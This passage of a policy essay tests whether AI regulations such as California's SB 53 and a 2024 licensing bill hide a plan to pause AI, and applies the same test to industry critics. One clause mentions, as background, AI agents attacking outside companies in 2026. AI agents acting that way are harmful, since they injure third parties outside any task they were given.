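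### The checklist applied to SB 53 and a licensing bill

California's SB 53 does well on the first two checks. Its publishing and reporting requirements serve its stated aim of transparency, and it gives no official the power to block training. Legislators also removed the audits and adjustable coverage, which anyone planning to turn the bill into a pause would have wanted to keep.

Nobody has produced a private document in which the law's author or sponsors planned a halt that they denied in public. This is only weak evidence that they had no such plan, because investigators have not searched their files the way they searched the Commerce Department's.

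A critic's best evidence is the sponsors' later behaviour. Encode and the Secure AI Project went on to sponsor SB 27. People who had wanted a slowdown all along would very probably have done this once they had the chance, but so might people who changed their minds after AI agents attacked outside companies in 2026. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the probability of sponsoring SB 27 was 0.8 with a hidden plan and 0.4 without one. The odds of a hidden plan would then double, and a suspicion of 6% would become about 12%. This evidence could also have counted against the charge, which would have looked much weaker if both groups had opposed SB 27.

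Even if those two sponsors had a hidden plan, the critic would still have to connect it to the people who made the law. Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, would probably have signed a transparency law whatever its sponsors privately hoped, so SB 53 passes the same-decision test fairly easily.

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill is a harder case. Its stated aim was safer AI, and a permit system is a natural way to pursue that. But a trade judge would ask whether its drafters had considered a less restrictive option, such as a fixed set of tests that a company could pass, instead of the bill's broad grounds for refusing permits.

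Two of the other checks give almost no information, because the bill never got far enough for Congress to amend it and no agency ever used the powers in it. The center talked of a "stop button" in one announcement and of safeguarding AI in another, which differ in tone but do not contradict each other. A critic can reasonably say that the bill might have worked as a pause, but its drafters did not hide the permits.

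### The same standard for the accusers

Supporters of thresholds sometimes accuse their critics of talking about startups and innovation to hide a profit motive. Rejecting the critics' argument because of that motive would also be the genetic fallacy. David Sacks's investments as a venture capitalist have no bearing on whether a 10^25 threshold would burden startups.

The first way to test an accuser's sincerity is to check whether the remedy they support fits their complaint. Dean Ball objected to basing the regulation of models on compute but accepted reporting requirements at the frontier, which is consistent with his stated reason being the real one. Sacks said he preferred product liability to an approval regime. That would be more credible if he backed a serious liability bill, and less so if he opposed every one.

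How critics respond to concessions is also informative. AI companies opposed SB 53 even though it lacked most of what they had disliked in SB 1047. This suggests that they had objections beyond their earlier complaints about particular clauses. They did explain their opposition publicly, with a slippery-slope argument. It is harder to excuse the opponents who kept saying that SB 1047 required a guarantee of safety after the text had ruled that out. They may have been careless or found the old slogan useful, and nothing published so far shows which.

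No leaked document shows an investor or lobbyist admitting that the concern for startups was a pretence. Their financial interests are mostly public, since venture capital firms are known to invest for profit. By the standard of the census case, an investor who wants to make money and also believes that regulation harms innovation has mixed motives, not a contrived reason. Supporters of compute thresholds who apply that distinction to a campaigner who hopes for a pause have to apply it to the investor too.

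Brian Chau's accusation that Senator Wiener saved his concessions on SB 1047 for August is testable, and the dates of the amendments only partly support it. Weiss-Blatt's broader claim of an "influence operation" is much harder to refute, because almost anything a well-funded group does in public can count as influence. The same is true of the claim that industry money explains all opposition to thresholds.
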